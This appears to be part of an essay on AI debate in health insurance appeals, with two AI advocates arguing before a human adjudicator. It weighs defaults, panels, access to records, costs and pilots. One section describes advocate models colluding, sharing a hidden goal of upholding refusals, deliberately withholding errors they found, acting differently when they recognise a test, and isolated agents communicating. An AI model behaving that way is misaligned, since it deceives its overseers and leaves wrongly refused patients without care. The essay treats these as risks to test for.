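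If the figures carried over to the 1,000 appeals, the adjudicator would rule on 276 of them, correcting about 21 wrong refusals and overturning about 62 right ones. If every other refusal stood, the errors would rise from 100 to 141. This would still be slightly better than having no appeals if leaving a wrong refusal in place were four times as bad as overturning a right one, with 379 units of harm instead of 400. Overturning the other 724 refusals would add about 650 wrongful reversals. Filtering by confidence still requires a default, which would decide most of the cases.

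If unresolved refusals stand, the challenger must make the adjudicator at least 85% confident, while the defender only has to keep her below that threshold. But confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did when people talked to a lone consultant (from an average of 57 to 73) and in the group discussions after a debate (from 66 to 71). An insurer that let adjudicators discuss cases before rating their confidence would therefore get more rulings above the threshold, but they would not necessarily be more accurate.

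Forcing a panel to agree may be worse than recording that it is split. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold particular beliefs. When the panels had to reach consensus, the share of correct group verdicts fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels where most judges started with the right general belief, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it did not. Human jurors may behave differently, but an insurer using an AI panel could treat a split vote as a reason to look for another outcome.

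### Outcomes other than upholding or overturning

Courts often give temporary relief while a dispute continues. A judge may order someone not to demolish a building until the case is heard, partly because demolition cannot be undone. The insurer could similarly pay for a short trial of the treatment. This would also provide evidence about whether the treatment works, which nobody can normally collect after a refusal.

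Suppose 500 hearings end unresolved, and the refusal was right in 450 of them and wrong in 50. If a trial of the treatment does a tenth of the harm of a full wrongful reversal and reliably shows who benefits, offering trials to all 500 patients does 45 units of harm. Upholding all the refusals would do 200, and overturning them all would do 450. Few treatments fit these assumptions. The trial must be short, safe to stop and able to show an effect quickly, so it might suit an arthritis drug but not an operation.

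The adjudicator could instead send the case back for a new decision on narrower grounds. American courts similarly tend to judge a government agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and return the case if those reasons don't hold up. In the patient's case, the adjudicator could tell the system to decide again without counting the half-dose course as a failed treatment. If the refusal depended on that mistake, the new decision might authorise the treatment. Otherwise, the defender would have a simpler decision to defend. The insurer would need to limit how often a case could return, since the system might keep producing new reasons that nobody could check.

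The insurer could refer unresolved cases to its doctors, but they are less accurate than its system. Suppose they are right 80% of the time about the 500 unresolved cases. They would correct 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and overturn 90 of the 450 right ones, leaving 100 errors, compared with 50 if every refusal stood. But if leaving a wrong refusal in place is four times as bad as overturning a right one, referral does less harm, 130 units compared with 200. The insurer could also ask the doctors only the question the adjudicator couldn't settle, such as whether half the usual dose was enough for this patient.

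An insurer might also refer unresolved cases to a panel of AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' seven-member panels, discussion raised the accuracy of individual judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models. When they were copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. The mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models caused the improvement. Even 64.3% is far too low to justify overturning the decisions of a system that is right nine times out of ten.

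Finally, the adjudicator could penalise arguments that she can't check. In a mild version, she would ignore either side's claims if the advocate couldn't connect them to something she could verify, and rule on what remained. In a harsher version, an advocate who made such a claim would lose the appeal. This would do more to deter advocates from trying to confuse her, but it would also punish honest advocates whose knowledge doesn't break down into small steps. If nothing checkable remains, even the mild version helps whichever side the default favours.

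Before choosing a default, the insurer can measure how much each option rewards advocates for confusing the adjudicator. It could train one set of advocates under a rule that undecided refusals stand and another under a rule that they are overturned, then run both sets on old cases with known answers. It would then calculate the share of wrong refusals left undecided with the first set and the share of correct refusals left undecided with the second.

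## What an appeal needs beyond the debate itself

In the examples so far, both advocates have the patient's whole file, each argues to defeat the other, and the question usually has a right answer. An insurer can't assume any of this in a real appeal. It also has to consider what the patient gets from the hearing and how much of the adjudicator's time each appeal takes.

### Access to the file and the system

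The challenger can find the half dose by reading the file, but the file doesn't show whether the half dose affected the decision. For that, the challenger needs records of which version of the system made the decision, which pages it processed and what reasons it gave at the time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI explanations of government decisions, warns against agencies writing explanations afterwards to discourage appeals.

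The challenger also needs to run the system again on an altered file. If the challenger removes the half-dose course and the system then authorises the treatment, the adjudicator learns that the refusal depended on that entry, without having to judge any medical question. The entry may still have been a good reason to refuse. Because an AI system can give different answers to the same file, the challenger should run each version several times.

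American public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have struggled to get this kind of access. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 defenders and people who work with them about software that helps the government convict people, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

Some defenders never learned that the police had used software. According to one interviewee, the police would mention only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect. In other cases nobody had kept proper records. One defender said that officers had to save only a screenshot of the first eight facial recognition results, out of about 200. Companies refused to release code or descriptions of how their software worked, calling them trade secrets. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have barred an expert from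 telling the court about a fault without the company's permission.

Forensic laboratories often ran the DNA software only on the prosecution's theory of the crime. A defender could ask for another run, but some laboratories told the prosecutors about such requests, which gave away the defence's strategy. The interviews cover only the defence's side, and 17 people are too few to show how common each problem is. Still, an insurer could easily create the same problems, even unintentionally.

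An insurer could log every refusal in full before anyone appeals and give the challenger, the AI arguing for the patient, a private copy of the deciding system that the defending AI can't observe. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle if the challenger runs on the insurer's own computers, because it can test the system without taking anything away. But the insurer then controls the patient's advocate, so an outside body should be able to inspect the logs.

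Several interviewees also said that when they came close to testing the software in court, the prosecutor or the company withdrew the evidence, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. This helped the client but left the next defendant facing the same untested software. An insurer could likewise authorise a treatment whenever a challenger found a fault in the system, without fixing the fault. It should have to record the fault and reconsider every other refusal it may have affected.

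Sometimes neither side has the information that would settle the case. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that has handled online sellers' appeals since January 2026 and can ask for more information instead of deciding. The system agreed with human checkers in 132 of its first 136 cases. In three of the four disagreements, it asked for more information when the checker rejected the appeal. The checkers had tools the system lacked, including physical checks of warehouse stock, and better reasoning about the documents would not have replaced those checks.

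Deciding without such information can do great harm. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports that in 2015 Michigan's automated unemployment benefits system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. Many had their wages or tax refunds seized before the errors came to light.

An insurer might also want somebody neutral to assemble the evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a design for AI grading in which a separate examiner establishes the facts before an advocate and a challenger argue about them. The examiner must not comment on quality, because a model that has already reached a verdict gathers facts selectively to support it. In the appeal, an examiner could list every prescription with its dose and dates. If the examiner were another copy of the deciding system, it might overlook the same pages, so the advocates would need the right to add to its list.

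### Shared blind spots and cooperation

A challenger copied from the deciding system may share its mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong, and the challenger overlooks the mistake in 60 of them. Its objections in those 60 cases are no better than its objections to correct refusals, so the adjudicator who is right 88% of the time overturns only 12% of those 60 refusals, or about 7. She overturns 88% of the other 40, or about 35. She therefore corrects about 42 of the wrong refusals, instead of the 88 she would correct if the challenger found every mistake.

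Rewarding the advocates for opposite results is meant to stop a challenger from finding a mistake and keeping quiet about it. It doesn't help when the challenger fails to find the mistake.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so no agreement can make both advocates better off. If the challenger keeps quiet, the defender gains whatever the challenger loses. Taking turns to lose only moves points back and forth. The advocates can both gain by cooperating only if they share some other reward, such as a bonus for short hearings.

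Even strictly opposed rewards may fail in training, because training cannot reward a challenger for mentioning a kind of mistake it never tries mentioning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' safety case for debate therefore depends on evidence that the advocates would not earn much more reward by trying more strategies, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

Training may also have given the advocates goals other than a high score. For example, if both are copies of the model that made the decision, they might both aim to have it upheld. A challenger with that goal would have no incentive to win. Keeping the advocates in separate systems may not stop them from cooperating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

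An insurer could test whether a challenger deliberately stays silent by planting errors in old files. Suppose a copy of the model finds 160 of 200 planted errors when asked to review the files neutrally. If the model raises 155 of those errors as a challenger, it is probably not holding much back. If it raises only 90, it is leaving out many errors it can find. Passing this test would not rule out cooperation between the advocates, because a model might recognise the test and behave differently in real appeals.

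Advocates from different developers would share fewer blind spots and might find it harder to cooperate. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* similarly argues that on panels of AI arbitrators, models with different training histories would average out one another's leanings. Averaging doesn't help with two advocates, though, and if one argues better, it may win when it is wrong.

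How much this matters depends on why the better advocate wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an advocate that notices a point the other missed, which gives the judge useful information, and one that only presents the same points more attractively. To tell these apart, the researchers had four models argue both sides of 15 disputes before AI judges. The models argued both with and without seeing the original arguments in each dispute. If the better advocate wins because of its content, giving both models those arguments should narrow the gap.

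The insurer could also hold each hearing twice, with the models switching sides and a different adjudicator the second time. If the same model won both times, its skill may have mattered more than the case. A cheaper option is to have a model from another developer read the file before the hearing and pass its objections to the challenger. The advocates would stay equally skilled, and the challenger would no longer depend on its own model to notice every mistake.

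### Disputes with no right answer

Suppose the advocates agree that the treatment has a 15% chance of helping the patient, and on its side effects and price. The defender says 15% is too low to justify the treatment, and the challenger says it is enough. They no longer disagree about any fact, so a debate can't reveal which of them is right. The adjudicator may find one side more convincing, but nobody could check her ruling against a correct answer.

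The usual measures of accuracy don't apply to such a ruling, but the insurer can still measure consistency. If 20 adjudicators heard the same debate and 11 upheld the refusal while 9 overturned it, the result would depend heavily on which adjudicator the patient got. More persuasive advocates might make the adjudicators agree more often without making their rulings any better.

Many disputes mix fact and value. *Learning When Not to Decide* discusses vague legal standards, such as "good cause", that somebody has to interpret against the facts of each case. The insurer has the same problem if it requires patients to have "properly tried" a cheaper drug first. What dose the patient took is a question of fact, and so is the much harder question of whether a full dose would have worked. How long she should have to put up with a cheaper drug before the insurer pays for a better one is a question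 of value.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that people set the strategy and values while AI systems connect claims to evidence. The insurer could apply this by publishing a rule, such as authorising any treatment with at least a 10% chance of a specified benefit. The advocates would then argue only about whether this patient's chance is at least 10%. A fixed rule treats similar patients alike, but it also prevents the adjudicator from making an exception for a patient whose circumstances the rule didn't anticipate.

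Someone also has to decide how much benefit is enough. A rule that requires a 30% reduction in pain will exclude a patient who would have been happy with 20%. She knows better than either advocate how much pain she will accept, so the adjudicator should ask her.

### Whether the patient has had a say

People value having a say apart from the result, according to research on procedural justice, which is how fair a process seems to the people who go through it. Jin and Salehi also cite studies in which how fair people found an automated decision depended on whether they could contest it and on how the appeal worked.

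An AI challenger can argue against the refusal without giving the patient a say. It looks for the point most likely to win, so it might argue only about the half dose and leave out the side effects that she most wants somebody to hear about. It might also concede something she disputes to make its main argument more credible. A human lawyer can do the same, but a client can usually question and dismiss her lawyer.

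The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings to settle disputes outside court, has tried to deal with part of this problem. In 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it before the system analyses the dispute. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the association describes helping parties feel heard as the centre of the project, but this stated aim doesn't show how losing parties felt.

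The insurer could let the patient correct the challenger's summary of her case and then speak to the adjudicator herself. The adjudicator would have to respond to her statement in the ruling. The patient might supply a fact missing from the file, but a moving statement could also lead the adjudicator to overturn a correct refusal. Barring the statement from affecting the ruling would prevent this, but then the patient would only appear to have a say.

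### The adjudicator's hours

A short hearing might take about two hours of the adjudicator's time: 15 minutes with the patient, 5 minutes reading six arguments of 150 words, 30 minutes checking ten cited pages, 25 minutes asking questions and thinking, and 45 minutes writing her reasons. These figures are guesses, but the total is not far from the length of a small court case. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that the trial of a £7,000 claim with several witnesses took three hours, and the judge gave the decision later.

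The table compares this hearing with more careful versions. Its figures are based on one minute for each small ruling, two minutes for each page of the file, and 1,600 working hours a year.

| Kind of hearing | Hours per appeal | Hours per 1,000 appeals | Full-time staff for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short debate | 2 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Short debate, repeated with sides swapped | 4 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
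| 292 small rulings by one person | 4.9 | 4,900 | 3 |
| 292 small rulings by juries of seven | 34 | 34,100 | 21 |
| Reading all 900 pages, with no advocates | 30 | 30,000 | 19 |

A short debate takes about a fifteenth as long as reading the file. If a jury of seven hears a debate on every small ruling, the debates take longer than reading the whole file, although laypeople who read it all would still not understand the medicine.

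The number of appeals may change more than the hours each one takes. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the presenter says that fewer than 1% of Americans with denied claims on one kind of health plan tried to appeal, because the process was too long or too confusing. If an insurer refused 100,000 requests a year and 1% of those patients appealed, short debates of two hours each would take 2,000 hours. If AI tools made appealing easy and 10% appealed, they would take 20,000 hours.

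A system can make many mistakes even if few people appeal. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites an 82% reversal rate on appeal in Medicare Advantage, a form of private health insurance for older Americans, and says that confusing letters discourage patients from appealing. Making appeals easier would help patients who were wrongly refused, but it would also bring an insurer with a more accurate system many more appeals against correct refusals.

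### What anyone has tried

As of October 2026, no court, arbitration body or company appears to have had two opposing AI advocates argue before a human for a binding ruling. Several projects have tried parts of this arrangement.

The closest example in form is a simulated trial from a Japanese company, Legal AI. ASCII's *AI弁護士が議論を交わし判決までをシミュレーション、「AI模擬裁判」サービス開始* describes how one AI system argues for the plaintiff and another for the defendant over several rounds. A third then gives a judgment, which is for information only. The service highlights the points on which the opposing system pressed the user's side hardest, so the user can look for more evidence before a real trial.

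In the AI Arbitrator, a human makes the final ruling, but only one AI system advises her. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, the parties agree that the system will make a preliminary decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. National Law Review reports that early tests suggested savings of about 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. These figures come from the association and don't measure whether arbitrators notice when a draft is wrong.

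Bell (2025) describes a 2023 practice arbitration in Brazil in which ChatGPT argued against law students before a human tribunal and answered its questions. At the UNC School of Law in 2025, students argued both sides of a fictional robbery case and three AI models acted as the jury. All three found that the prosecution had not proved its case.

Both sides in health insurance disputes are increasingly using AI, but no one has designed a hearing for this. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, reports that patients and doctors are using AI tools to fight coverage denials while American states try to limit insurers' use of AI. These tools can strengthen a patient's appeal, but the two sides don't share a complete record or take turns under common rules.

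The AI Arbitrator would be a convenient place to test the full arrangement. Researchers could take old construction disputes, plant errors in some of the draft decisions, and give the drafts to human arbitrators. Half of the arbitrators would see only the draft, and the other half would also read a defender and a challenger arguing about it. The researchers would need about 80 flawed drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 320 sound drafts in each group to detect a rise in the share wrongly changed from 3% to 8%, so a trial large enough to detect the benefit could easily be too small to detect the harm.
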